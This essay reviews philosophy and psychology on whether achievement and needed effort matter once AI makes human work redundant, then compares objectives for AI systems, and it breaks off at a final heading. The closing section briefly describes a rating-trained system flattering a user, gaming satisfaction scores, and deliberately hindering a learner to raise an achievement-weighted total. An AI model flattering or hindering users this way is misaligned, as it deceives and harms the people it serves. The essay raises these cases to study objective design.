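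The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that actually produces value. Hammerton reports that Bostrom admits life in deep utopia would fail this test, since redundant people couldn't produce value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and love the good things around us, which his utopians would have better opportunities to do than we have. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh great pleasure against a lack of meaning, which we would need to know to decide whether the pleasure makes up for that lack.

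Bostrom may concede too much to Metz. The messenger with another man behind him still produced something valuable, although the village would have got it anyway. Similarly, a father who cooks dinner in deep utopia has fed his family, even if a machine would otherwise have done so. But the machine would have cooked better. This hardly matters with dinner, but a surgeon who insisted on operating when a machine was safer would be harming her patient for the sake of her own achievement. People made redundant by machines could therefore still contribute where a slightly worse result hurts nobody, but not in the work where success matters most.

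Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a different objection, that Bostrom is asking about people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which Bostrom mentions only briefly. If people can live well without purposes, as O'Connor suggested about idleness, they lose less to deep redundancy. But people who do want to achieve things would still lose something, and a change of culture wouldn't show that they had been wrong to want this. Agatonović (2025) observes that people have traditionally realised themselves through work, which is a reason to take this loss seriously.

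### Danaher on games and on gaps at work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher argues that most of us would be better off without paid work, but he worries that if machines also take over science and other attempts to improve the world, they will cut the link between what people do and what happens. He considers having people merge with machines to keep up with them, but he prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people play games and build worlds of their own. He calls an activity virtual when little depends on its result, so a game of football on grass counts, even though the players' skills and friendships would be real.

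This develops Suits's idea of a Utopia of games, so the philosopher Christopher Yorke's objection to Suits applies here too. As Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Suits said that we should start devising wonderful games now but never made clear what they would be like. Yorke concludes that we can't understand the ideal that Suits is recommending. But people in 1400 knew what it was to enjoy a difficult game, even though none of them could have described *World of Warcraft*. Yorke's objection better supports a weaker conclusion, that we can't say a life of games would be excellent when we don't know whether anyone can invent games good enough to fill it.

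A virtual utopia would also lack whatever the messenger gained by saving a village. Danaher can accept this and say that a world where villages need saving is worse overall.

The question also arises in the jobs people still have. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) argues that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful and that automation opens "achievement gaps". Suppose software finds a tumour and a radiologist clicks to approve the finding. The patient gets the right treatment, but the radiologist can hardly call the diagnosis her achievement. Her case is like that of the climber with the hidden rope, except that she knows she is being helped.

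Danaher and Nyholm compare this with the better-known worry about responsibility gaps, where a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard agrees that automation threatens achievement at work but denies that this creates achievement gaps. He thinks the comparison with responsibility rests on ambiguities. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the radiologist, who has lost the chance to make the diagnosis whether or not we call the loss an achievement gap.

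Lucas Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) separates the claim that automation takes away some achievements from the stronger claim that it leaves people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. Scripter argues against the stronger claim by describing situations in which automation would improve people's chances. A radiologist, for instance, might spend the time that software saves her on scans it can't read. This is a good reply as long as such scans exist, but in what Bostrom calls deep redundancy they don't.

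Employers could keep some diagnoses for people, and Danaher and Nyholm discuss ways of preserving room for human achievement at work. But if the software is more accurate, reserving cases for the radiologist makes her work a little like a game, because someone has put the obstacle there on purpose. It also exposes patients to a greater risk of error that they haven't agreed to.

### Challenges that belong to a life

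Yudkowsky doesn't want challenges to feel like games that somebody has supplied. In *High Challenge*, he calls computer games "synthetic work" and imagines them getting easier and easier until the player stares forever at a screen showing that she has won. He would rather replace dull work with better work than remove work altogether.

Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* adds that a life shouldn't break up into episodes without lasting consequences. A long series of video games doesn't make a life story, however good each game is. One reader replied that people can learn from virtual experiences, talk about them, and compete or cooperate in them. That is true of the woman who led her team against the castle, if she is still friends with the team ten years later, but less true of someone who starts a new game each week with strangers. The runner's marathon fits Yudkowsky's requirement better than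 either, because each season's training built on the last.

Yudkowsky also thinks that most people dislike being overshadowed, so vastly superior minds should not compete with them. A chess player can put up with knowing that computers play better, since she competes only against people. The mathematician at the start has a harder time because she wanted to find the proof first, and she can't if a machine publishes it before her. If she only wanted to find it for herself, she could still do so by not reading the machine's proof.

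Yudkowsky suspects that offering a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who always refuses. This doesn't seem true of every challenge, since marathon runners know they could take a taxi and don't find their races less real. It is more plausible for a sailor crossing an ocean alone with a button that would bring a helicopter in five minutes. Part of what she wanted was to have to rely on herself, and she can't get that by promising not to press the button.

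### Whether being needed is good in itself

The sailor values her effort having stakes. She seems to want it to be necessary, but she chose her voyage, and nobody else needs her to reach the far shore. The messenger's run also had stakes, but it made a contribution too, and the villagers were grateful for it. To find out whether needed effort has a value of its own, we have to take away the stakes, the contribution and the gratitude and see whether any value remains.

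Suppose a man who lives alone has to carry water up a hill every morning. He needs the water, but he dislikes the work, learns nothing from it, and gets no thanks for it. Then the council lays a pipe to his house, and he is glad of it. It would be strange to tell him that he has lost something good. If he misses the walk, he can still take it, carrying water if he likes.

If the man is soon bored, as Kaczynski would expect, he can find another goal. He may also miss being good at something hard, or having neighbours rely on him for their water. Necessary work often brings these goods, but other pursuits can too. The racer has something at stake in his race and gets respect from the other runners. He could also contribute by coaching them.

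A defender of needed effort could reply that the water carrier is a bad example because he needs only the water and doesn't need to be the one who fetches it. A father whose small daughter will fall asleep only if he sings to her is in a different position. If a machine learned to sing in his voice, and she slept just as well, he might feel he had lost something even if he had found the singing tiresome. Even if nobody else ever knew about the singing, so that he can't be missing recognition, he seems to have lost part of his relationship with her rather than the necessity of the work. If she slept soundly without any song but still liked him to sing, he would have lost very little.

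## Evidence on substitute goals and on lives without material need

The man who no longer has to carry his water may be bored within a month, or content with his walks. Kaczynski predicted that such people would find the goals they chose less satisfying than the ones they lost. To test this properly, a researcher would have to make half of a large group work for their food and water, give the other half equally demanding hobbies, and keep everyone's income, social contact and status the same for several years. Nobody has done this, but psychologists and economists have studied situations that resemble parts of it.

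### Going back to an interrupted task

The oldest experiments come from the students of Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who taught in Berlin in the 1920s. In *Die Wiederaufnahme unterbrochener Handlungen* (the resumption of interrupted actions), Ovsiankina (1928) asked people to untangle metal rings, copy a mosaic or wind up a knotted ball of yarn, and stopped them before they finished. Sometimes she gave them another task. Other times she made the interruption look accidental, for example by dropping a box of nails for them to help pick up, or by ringing a hidden bell so that a colleague would come in and ask for help next door. She then watched whether they went back to the first task unprompted.

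In her first series, she interrupted 28 people a total of 141 times. They always returned to the original task after a staged accident, and they returned 79% of the time after a second task, usually within 20 seconds of being free. When she told people not to finish, more of them held back, but about as many still showed that they wanted to finish.

Nobody needed the mosaic that Ovsiankina's participants copied, and they had not thought of copying it until she asked them. Lewin's group said that taking on a task creates a "quasi-need". Prentice (1944) explains that, in this theory, an intention creates a tension in the person, which remains if the task is interrupted. Even if this theory is wrong, Ovsiankina's counts of resumed tasks suggest that people can come to care about an arbitrary result within minutes, as Nguyen says game players do.

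Ovsiankina also checked whether people went back only because they were bored. She left some of them alone for 10 to 15 minutes with the tasks from that session. If the table held only finished tasks, or tasks they had passed up a chance to finish, they often became bored but hardly ever resumed one in earnest. So the people who went back had wanted to finish a particular task, not just to have something to do. Kaczynski's power process is a need for goals in general, which these experiments don't measure.

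Two of her findings bear on what people want from a goal. When she finished a task for people, they all said something was left over. The collector whose aunt leaves him the last coin might say the same. When people finished the task themselves, they typically felt relieved and satisfied and then lost interest, even if they had been desperate to get back to it. On Heathwood's version of desire theory, which counts how much people want something while they have it, finishing did them very little good.

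People also returned more often to tasks with a definite end than to open-ended ones, such as threading beads from a large supply. This may be one reason runners like to aim for a round number, since running has no natural finish.

Another of Lewin's students, Bluma Zeigarnik, reported that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, a meta-analysis of both effects, Ghibellini and Meier (2025) note that the memory advantage has been particularly hard to replicate. Ovsiankina's counts don't depend on it, because she recorded what people did rather than what they remembered.

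### What makes a substitute work

Two more members of the group, Lissner and Mahler, used this method in 1933 to find out when a second task takes the place of the first. They judged one second task a better substitute than another if fewer people returned to the first task afterward. According to Nowlis (1941), in *The Influence of Success and Failure*, how well a second task replaced the first depended on how similar the two were, how hard the second was, with harder tasks working better, and whether the person carried it out or only imagined or talked about it.

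Lissner found that people were much more likely to return to the first task and finish it when the second seemed separate from it. In that case, 85% went back to the first task in some way and 70% finished it. When the two tasks seemed connected, 43% went back, some only in thought, and nobody finished.

Nowlis ran her own experiment with 210 male students at Yale. Each man had to get eight balls into the cogs of a wheel inside a glass-topped box, and she stopped him when he had six in place. She sent 20 men downstairs to write references on a blackboard, and 70% resumed the ball puzzle when they came back. She gave another 20 a jigsaw to complete, and only 25% went back to the ball puzzle and finished it. The blackboard task took about as long as the jigsaw, so the delay doesn't explain the difference.

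The jigsaw had little in common with the ball puzzle. Nowlis suggested that the jigsaw still worked as a substitute because both puzzles gave the men something to complete, a chance to do well and a way to avoid doing badly. If she is right, very different goals can replace each other when a person wants the same thing from both, as when a retired footballer who loved competing takes up bridge.

She also told some men that they had done very well at the jigsaw and others that they had been unusually slow. Praise made the jigsaw a worse substitute, though we might expect the opposite. Of the men she praised, 52% went back and finished the ball puzzle, compared with 28% of those who heard no comment and 23% of those she criticised. If we also count men who went back only briefly, or who picked the ball puzzle when she asked them to choose, the gap is smaller, at 80%, 67% and 65%.

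When Nowlis asked which puzzle they liked better, men tended to prefer one she had praised them for. The men she praised are therefore unlikely to have gone back because the jigsaw disappointed them. It seems more likely that praise made men keen to try again, while criticism made them wary of another failure. So going back shows how much a person still wants the first goal, but it doesn't measure how satisfying he found the second.

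In all these experiments, someone blocked a goal that the participant already had. They are therefore more relevant to the pianist with the ruined hand, who took up chess partly to replace the piano. If Lissner's results hold over decades as well as over half an hour, the pianist might do better with something difficult that he sees as a continuation of his music, such as conducting.

The runner had no unfinished goal for the marathon to replace. Kaczynski could object that human beings are made to work for their food and that modern life has interrupted this work, leaving her with an unfinished goal. We can test this as Ovsiankina tested her subjects, by seeing whether the runner returns to the interrupted task when she is free to. Most runners don't forage in their free time. Many people do fish or grow vegetables they could buy, which gives Kaczynski some support, but few of them stop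 buying food at the supermarket.

### Giving up goals and taking up others

Outside the laboratory, people often have to abandon goals for good. In 2003 the psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues surveyed 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. They asked how easily people stop pursuing a goal they can't reach and how readily they find new ones. People who found it easier to let go and start on something else tended to report greater well-being.

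In 2020 Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath combined results from 31 samples. The correlation with quality of life was about 0.1 for giving up unattainable goals and about 0.2 for taking up new ones. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the differences in quality of life between people, and some of it may reflect the effect of quality of life on taking up goals, since cheerful people find it easier to take an interest in something new.

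The questionnaire also doesn't record what the new goals are. A man who gives up his career and nurses his wife can score the same as one who gives it up and builds model railways. So this research is weak evidence that people who have lost a goal are better off if they find another. It doesn't show whether they benefit more when somebody needs what they are doing.

In 1999, the American psychologists Sheldon and Elliot reported three studies that followed people over time. Participants listed their personal goals and rated how much they pursued each one because somebody else wanted them to, because they would feel guilty otherwise, because they believed it was important, or because they enjoyed it. Sheldon and Elliot called a goal "self-concordant" when a person held it mainly for the last two reasons. People put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and so were more likely to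 attain them, and attaining them raised well-being more than attaining other goals did.

This measure doesn't match Kaczynski's distinction between real and artificial goals. Running a three-hour marathon is a self-concordant goal if the runner loves running, while keeping a job that pays for her food may not be. A freely chosen goal can also score low if the motive is guilt, as when someone takes up jigsaws because he would be ashamed to sit idle.

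Sheldon and Elliot traced the gain in well-being to daily experiences of autonomy, competence and closeness to others, which accumulated while people worked toward their goals. The runner's partner also had four years of such experiences. The results therefore give people a good reason to choose goals they care about, but they provide little evidence about whether finishing forty seconds sooner did the runner any good.

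### Losing a job

Much more evidence concerns people without paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews it to see how people might fare if machines took over most jobs. All four authors work at Google DeepMind. They selected studies using their own judgement rather than a fixed protocol, but favoured designs that can separate causes from effects.

Losing a job makes people less satisfied with their lives and harms their mental health. Studies find harm even when a whole factory closes and workers lose their jobs regardless of how happy they were, so the possibility that unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs doesn't fully explain it. The harm goes beyond the lost income and increases the longer a person is out of work. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year and still 11% more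 likely 20 years later.

Evidence about the unemployed doesn't show that people need necessary work to do well. The unemployed do need work, and economists count them as unemployed only if they are looking for it. They are more like Ovsiankina's subjects, who were interrupted during a task, than like people whose needs are met and who have taken up running.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that the unemployed suffer mainly because they lose things a job provides besides money: a structured day, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and shared purpose. David Fryer thought the main cause was lack of money, which also keeps people from planning their lives. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study of unemployed people that tested both explanations. Financial strain predicted their well-being best. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted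 it, but social contact and regular activity did not.

Shared purpose is the item closest to having a goal, and its effect gives some support to the view that we need one. But shared purpose means being part of something larger than one's own plans. A woman who trains alone for a marathon gets regular activity, and probably some structure, but not shared purpose. The study also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether a lack of purpose caused low spirits or the reverse.

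The best evidence about status comes from people who reach retirement age while they are out of work. In a German study, such people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23% once people passed the early retirement age. Reaching retirement age didn't give these people new goals. Chan and colleagues explain the improvement by social norms, which allow retired people, but not unemployed people, to be without a job.

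Status explains the harm of unemployment better than a blocked goal does. A man who retires from unemployment can also stop looking for a job he was never going to get, and Wrosch's research suggests that this might be a relief. But unemployment hurts people less when their partner is also out of work, or when many people of their sex in the same region are. Jobs are harder to find in such a region, so if the blocked goal were the main problem, we would expect unemployed people there to feel worse.

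Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole than employed people are. But some research finds that they feel about as good over an average day, because they spend more of it on leisure and many people don't enjoy working.

Having a necessary job doesn't guarantee satisfaction with it either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of 2013 data that found people tend to be less satisfied in jobs that machines could more easily do. This is partly because such jobs are less creative and more repetitive. Kaczynski would blame the lack of autonomy. Either way, the content of the work affects satisfaction, even though a dull job may pay for a person's food as well as an interesting one.

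### Retirement and voluntary work

Retired people provide a better test of what happens when work is no longer necessary. Most have an income, nobody thinks less of them for not working, and they can fill their days as they like. Chan and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% stayed much as they were, about 25% dipped and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. It found no group that got permanently worse, but it included only people who survived roughly eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

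If chosen goals were much less satisfying than necessary ones, we might expect more retired people to report a loss. But these studies compare retirement with the jobs people left, and Kaczynski thought poorly of those jobs too, so he could say that the retirees had swapped one surrogate activity for another.

The studies also show how much it matters whether people chose to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that something forced them out, such as illness or a layoff. They report worse physical and mental well-being than people who retired by choice, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. Looking after children is necessary work, so being needed did not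 make up for missing the work they wanted.

Retired people score slightly lower on questionnaires about purpose and meaning, although those who leave physically hard jobs with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. Memory and other mental abilities also decline in retirement. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different retirement rules and concluded that early retirement causes some of this decline. A perfectionist would count the decline as a loss even if the retired people felt well.

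Volunteering seems to help older people. Those who volunteer tend to have better health and report more satisfaction and purpose, especially if they feel appreciated. Healthy and cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer, so some of the difference probably existed before they started. Studies find benefits from as little as one hour a week, with only small gains beyond two. I would expect an hour a week to do very little for people who suffered mainly from having no demanding goal to fill their lives, so these findings fit better with the idea that volunteers benefit from company, thanks and a reason to leave the house.

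Volunteers usually do something that another person needs, so their work isn't a clear case of a substitute goal. Hobbies are a closer match. Chan and colleagues report that clubs, cooking and other leisure activities are associated with better mental health and less depression in old age, and that taking part in the arts is associated with better mental functioning. These studies don't separate the effect of having a goal from that of the exercise or company a hobby provides. To do that, researchers would have to compare, for example, members of a choir preparing for a competition with members of a similar choir that has no competition to prepare for.

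Caring for grandchildren allows a more direct comparison between degrees of being needed. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health. Those who are the children's main carers are needed much more, but they tend to be more stressed and have lower well-being. Their work is also much harder and often follows a family crisis, so these findings don't show that being needed lowers well-being. Still, they count somewhat against the view that effort satisfies people because somebody depends on it.

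### People who could afford to stop

Winning the lottery can remove a person's need for wages without taking away her job, her colleagues or her standing. In several studies of American and Swedish winners, between 85% and 89% kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, which wouldn't support a 35-year-old for life. But in one of the American studies the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

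By Kaczynski's standard, a job is almost entirely a surrogate activity for a millionaire who doesn't care about promotion. Most lottery winners kept their jobs anyway, and they were more likely to stay if their work was already rewarding and central to how they saw themselves. They may have wanted a goal, but they may equally have wanted their colleagues' company or a routine. Many Swedish winners also took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours, which suggests that they valued their work but had been doing more of it than they liked.

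These figures cover what winners chose but not how those choices turned out. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini reported in 2020 that 5 to 22 years after winning large prizes, Swedes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The study shows that money helped the winners, but because most winners keep working, it can't show how people fare when they have money and nothing they must do.

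Citizens of the Gulf states come somewhat closer to that position. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, most of these states gave a large share of their citizens secure government jobs with good pay and light workloads. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. If people needed to struggle for a living to be happy, we might expect the reverse, but the higher pay and security could easily hide any harm from having too little to do.

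Governments have also created jobs because people needed employment. During the Great Depression, the American government's Civilian Conservation Corps paid young men to plant trees and do other conservation work. Men who took part lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. A randomised experiment with a similar programme in the 1990s gave similar results. So work can do people good even when a government creates it partly to keep them busy. But the Corps also fed the men and taught them skills, and the trees were useful, so it is weak evidence about goals that nobody needs.

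People who save enough to stop working in their thirties or forties would be a better comparison. They have chosen to stop, can afford it and aren't yet old, so their position is very similar to the one the runner would be in if she gave up her job. Chan and colleagues recommend studying them but don't review any research on how they fare.

### Small-scale societies

Kaczynski also claimed that people who live by their own efforts are more content. The nearest thing to a test of this is a 2024 study by Eric Galbraith and colleagues, who surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world. Only 64% of the households had any cash income. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Four communities averaged above 8, as high as the most satisfied rich countries, while the least satisfied community averaged 5.1.

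This is strong evidence that people can be very satisfied with little money. It is weaker evidence that they are satisfied *because* they work for their food. Chan and colleagues cite an American average of 7.7, which is higher than the average in these communities, though people in different cultures may use such scales differently. People in all of these communities live close to the land, yet the communities' scores vary by about three points, so something else must account for much of the difference.

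People in the most satisfied communities may have close families, lifelong neighbours, a shared religion or beautiful surroundings. Kaczynski could say that these things go together with living by one's own efforts, but a person might get many of them by moving back to her home village and keeping her office job. The communities also differ from the hunter-gatherers of his manifesto, since many of the people farm, herd animals or earn some wages.

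The survey could include only living people. Where many children die of infections, the survivors may be quite content, but their answers leave out the greatest harm. Moen made a similar criticism of Kaczynski.

### Time spent on video games

People now spend a great deal of time on goals that others invented for them. Between 2000 and 2015, American men aged 21 to 30 cut their working hours by about 12%. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst found that these men had shifted much of their free time to video games and other recreational computing. Surveys suggested that young men had become happier over this period, although fewer had jobs and more lived with their parents.

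These young men don't seem to be suffering from a lack of real goals, but it isn't clear that games are the reason. Many of them were living on their parents' income, and a man who is happy playing at 25 may regret it at 40. The surveys also cover all young men, including those who never play games.

Studies of individual players find that time spent playing has little effect on well-being. In 2022 Matti Vuorre and colleagues followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks, using the companies' records of how long they played. More play didn't noticeably raise or lower their well-being. Their reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to tended to feel better than those who felt they had to. Sheldon and Elliot found much the same for goals in general.

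Between 2020 and 2022, Japanese shops used lotteries to decide who could buy scarce game consoles, which allowed Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues to test whether getting one affected wellbeing. Across 97,602 survey responses, getting a console reduced psychological distress and increased life satisfaction by between 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations. The upper end of that range is a substantial benefit from something nobody needs. But the study took place during the pandemic, when people had few other ways to spend an evening, and a console provides entertainment and company as well as goals.

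This research counts against the idea that chosen goals leave people miserable. But none of it compares a player who has just beaten a difficult level with someone who has just caught his dinner, so it can't rule out Kaczynski's more modest claim that most people would get somewhat more satisfaction from goals they needed to reach.

### What satisfaction scores can't settle

Researchers might settle that question with a better study, in which they match early retirees with people who move to subsistence farms on health, money and friends, and compare their satisfaction ten years later. If the farmers were consistently more satisfied, Kaczynski would have been right about the psychology, and someone choosing how to live would have a reason to consider farming.

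But the result would be about satisfaction, which can mean either how people feel from moment to moment or how they judge their lives to be going. Unemployed people may have pleasant enough days while judging that their lives are going badly. A hedonist who counts only momentary feelings will give more weight to the days, while someone who thinks that people have authority over their own lives may give more weight to the judgement. Surveys can show that the two measures differ, but they can't establish which is closer to well-being.

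People also judge their lives by standards they already hold. A woman who thinks achievement is important will probably be more satisfied if she believes she has achieved something. Her reported satisfaction then shows that she values achievement, but not that achievement is good for her. Ovsiankina's subjects felt that something was left over when she finished their tasks for them, but a hedonist can say that they were worse off only because of that feeling.

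The mistimed partner doesn't even have that feeling. If a researcher surveyed her and the runner a week after the race, they would give the same answers, and he couldn't tell from them whether her life had gone less well because her clock was slow.

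## What AI systems should optimise if achievement matters

An AI system trained to raise people's scores on satisfaction surveys could do as well by slowing the clock that times a runner as by improving her training. If achievement is good for people, developers need to think carefully about a system's objective, the quantity or standard they build or train it to advance.

Suppose a bus driver wants to learn a Chopin nocturne on the piano. His AI system can immediately play the piece through the speakers, better than he ever will, and it can also teach him. Which it should do depends on the objective its developers chose.

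### Reported satisfaction and satisfied preferences

Suppose the driver gives each evening with the system a rating from one to five, and the developers train it to get high ratings. His early practice is frustrating and the recording is lovely, so the system would tend to play him the recording. If he insisted on practising, it could raise his rating by praising him when he played badly. A hedonist could object to the praise only if it led to less pleasure later.

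Developers already use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses from a model, and training makes the model more likely to give responses like the ones they chose. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that this method rewards models for neat formatting and apparent confidence, because the people comparing responses often struggle to judge complex arguments. Better judges would notice the false praise, but the driver might still honestly rate the recording above an evening of practice.

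Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that these judges are usually assessing whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting their own satisfaction as users. A judge who read the driver's request for help with learning the piece could mark the recording as unhelpful, however much the driver enjoyed it. So a lot depends on what developers ask the judges.

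Another objective is to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and think it dominates work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most don't define values and rely on preferences instead. This objective seems to suit the driver better. He wants to play the nocturne himself, so a system that satisfied this preference would teach him.

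But the system first has to find out what he prefers. Many systems estimate preferences from choices. They use a formula in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the value the person expects from the option and *β* measures how reliably he chooses the best one. If *β* is zero, he chooses at random. Suppose the driver comes home tired, asks for the recording three nights out of four, and practises on the fourth. With *β* set to 1, the formula implies that listening is worth about 1.1 units more to him than practising, because he chooses it three times as often and the natural logarithm of three is about 1.1. He may care far more about practising but be too tired to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the formula treats every departure from a person's best choice as random, when people depart from it in systematic ways.

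*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences over different periods and at different levels of abstraction, and that it's unclear which should have authority. The driver wants to rest tonight but also to be able to play Chopin by the summer. A system could satisfy the first preference every night and leave the second unmet.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework. But even a narrow task like homework can include an achievement that the score leaves out. A pupil may know how she would trade correctness against length in an answer, but if the system gives her the answer, she hasn't done the exercise.

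### Completed tasks and the power to act

If the objective is to complete tasks, what the system does depends on how someone describes the task. It can complete "let me hear this nocturne" by playing the piece, but it can complete "get me playing this nocturne by June" only by teaching. Developers like tasks whose results they can check automatically, such as writing a program that passes its tests. These checks usually measure only whether the desired result came about, not who brought it about, so they don't distinguish an achievement from a windfall.

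Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, complain that current training often encourages AI agents to finish tasks on their own when they should be helping people reach their objectives. They propose training agents to increase empowerment, a person's ability to bring about the changes he wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had earlier suggested empowerment as a way to help people whose goals are hard to guess, since a person given more control over his surroundings can use that control for whatever goal he has.

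In the usual definition, empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's next *n* actions and the state that follows. Roughly, this is the most that knowing his actions could reveal about the outcome, across all the ways he might choose them. When the results of his actions are certain, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results he can produce. If the driver knows how to play four pieces of music, he has 2 bits of empowerment. Learning a fifth raises this to about 2.3 bits. If the system will play any of 1,024 pieces on request, he has 10 bits.

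By this measure a jukebox empowers him far more than a lesson does. Even if developers counted his own performance as a separate outcome, learning the nocturne would add one outcome to more than a thousand. To give the lesson much weight, they would have to measure what he can do with the system switched off.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) narrows the measure to states the person may want to reach. This helps because the driver doesn't want most of the 1,024 pieces. But the method infers these states from what he is currently doing, so it too could infer the wrong ones on evenings when he is tired.

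Ellis and colleagues use a simpler method to train a coding assistant. They cut off a program that a person wrote at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of what the person wrote next. They find the longest stretch of that text whose probability stays above a threshold, then train the assistant to write that much and stop. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.125. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.5, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 0.1, so the assistant learns to stop after three. The idea is that when text becomes hard to predict, the programmer probably has a decision to make.

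In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This suggests that people like help that stops before the important choices. It doesn't show what the participants could do on their own afterwards, or whether they felt the finished program was theirs.

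The method also suits an experienced programmer better than a beginner at the piano. The predictable parts of the nocturne include its repeating left-hand patterns, which the driver most needs to practise. If an assistant played them for him and left him to shape the melody, he would make the interesting decisions but never learn the piece.

Another difficulty is that achieving things often means giving up options. The driver will spend his evenings on one piece for six months, when he could have kept them free. A system that valued only his range of options might discourage him from starting.

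### Several goods with minimum levels

Developers could try to advance several goods and set a minimum for each, instead of choosing one measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines value as a lasting contribution to people's capabilities to flourish, including health, agency, relationships and sense of meaning. Below certain thresholds, more of one good can't compensate for too little of another.

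Suppose the recording gives the driver 9 points of enjoyment and 1 of skill, while a lesson gives him 5 of enjoyment and 4 of skill. If developers add the points, the recording scores 10 and the lesson 9, so the system plays the recording. If they require at least 3 points of skill, the system has to give the lesson.

The same rule would force lessons on the driver's neighbour, who only wants to hear some Chopin. Ruan can partly avoid this by measuring capabilities, since a neighbour who could learn the piano but chooses not to still has the capability. But then the driver may also meet the minimum whether or not he has a lesson tonight. Minimum levels of capability could protect him from gradually becoming unable to learn anything, but they don't determine what the system should do this evening.

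Someone also has to choose the goods and set the levels. Ruan leaves the exact formulas for later work. *Against Coercion* says that even experts in ethics would not all agree on any list of values. *Position* (2026) nevertheless argues for a fixed floor that nobody can negotiate away, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. A low floor would be easier to defend than a high one. People disagree about whether everyone should make music, but hardly anyone wants a system that leaves its users unable to notice its mistakes or stop using it.

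### What an achievement would have to add

All these objectives require some way to compare the result with the person's part in producing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the nocturne is worth 10 to the driver whoever plays it. The time and frustration of learning it subtract 4, and he has a three in four chance of succeeding. If he succeeds, the achievement adds a further amount, *A*.

If the system plays the piece, he gets 10. If he tries to learn it, he can expect 0.75 × (10 + *A*) − 4, which is greater than 10 only if *A* is more than about 8.7. With *A* at 9, his attempt is worth 10.25, so the system should let him try.

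The right value for *A* depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would set it at zero and count any pleasure in playing separately. Keller would set it higher the more productive effort the driver makes, and Hurka would set it higher the more complex the thing he learns. On Heathwood's version of desire theory, it depends on how much the driver still wants to be able to play the piece once he can.

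The value of the result matters too. If the result is worth *R*, the chance of success is *p* and the burden of trying is *c*, the attempt is better only when *A* is more than ((1 − *p*)*R* + *c*)/*p*. Perhaps 10 was too high for the nocturne, since the driver could hear a recording any day. If the result is worth only 1, *A* has to exceed about 5.7. If it is a treatment worth 1,000 to patients, *A* has to exceed about 339, and the scientist should let the machine find it. A system has less reason to take over when the goal is a substitute, because nobody needs the result and little is lost if the person fails.

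The system may also be able to change the numbers. Suppose it hides the fingering marks in the score, which tell a pianist which finger to use for each note. The piece becomes harder, so let *A* rise to 20, the cost to 6 and the chance of failure to 40%.

| What happens | Chance of success | Added by achievement | Cost | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The system plays the nocturne | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
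| The driver learns it by himself | 75% | 9 | 4 | 10.25 |
| The system hides the fingering | 60% | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| The system teaches him well | 90% | 9 | 4 | 13.1 |

Hiding the marks raises the total from 10.25 to 12, so a system that maximised this total would do better by hindering him than by leaving him alone. Good teaching alone raises it to 13.1, but hindering him could still add to that. If the system taught him well and also hid the marks, and he then succeeded 75% of the time, the total would be 16.5.

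### Doing everything for people

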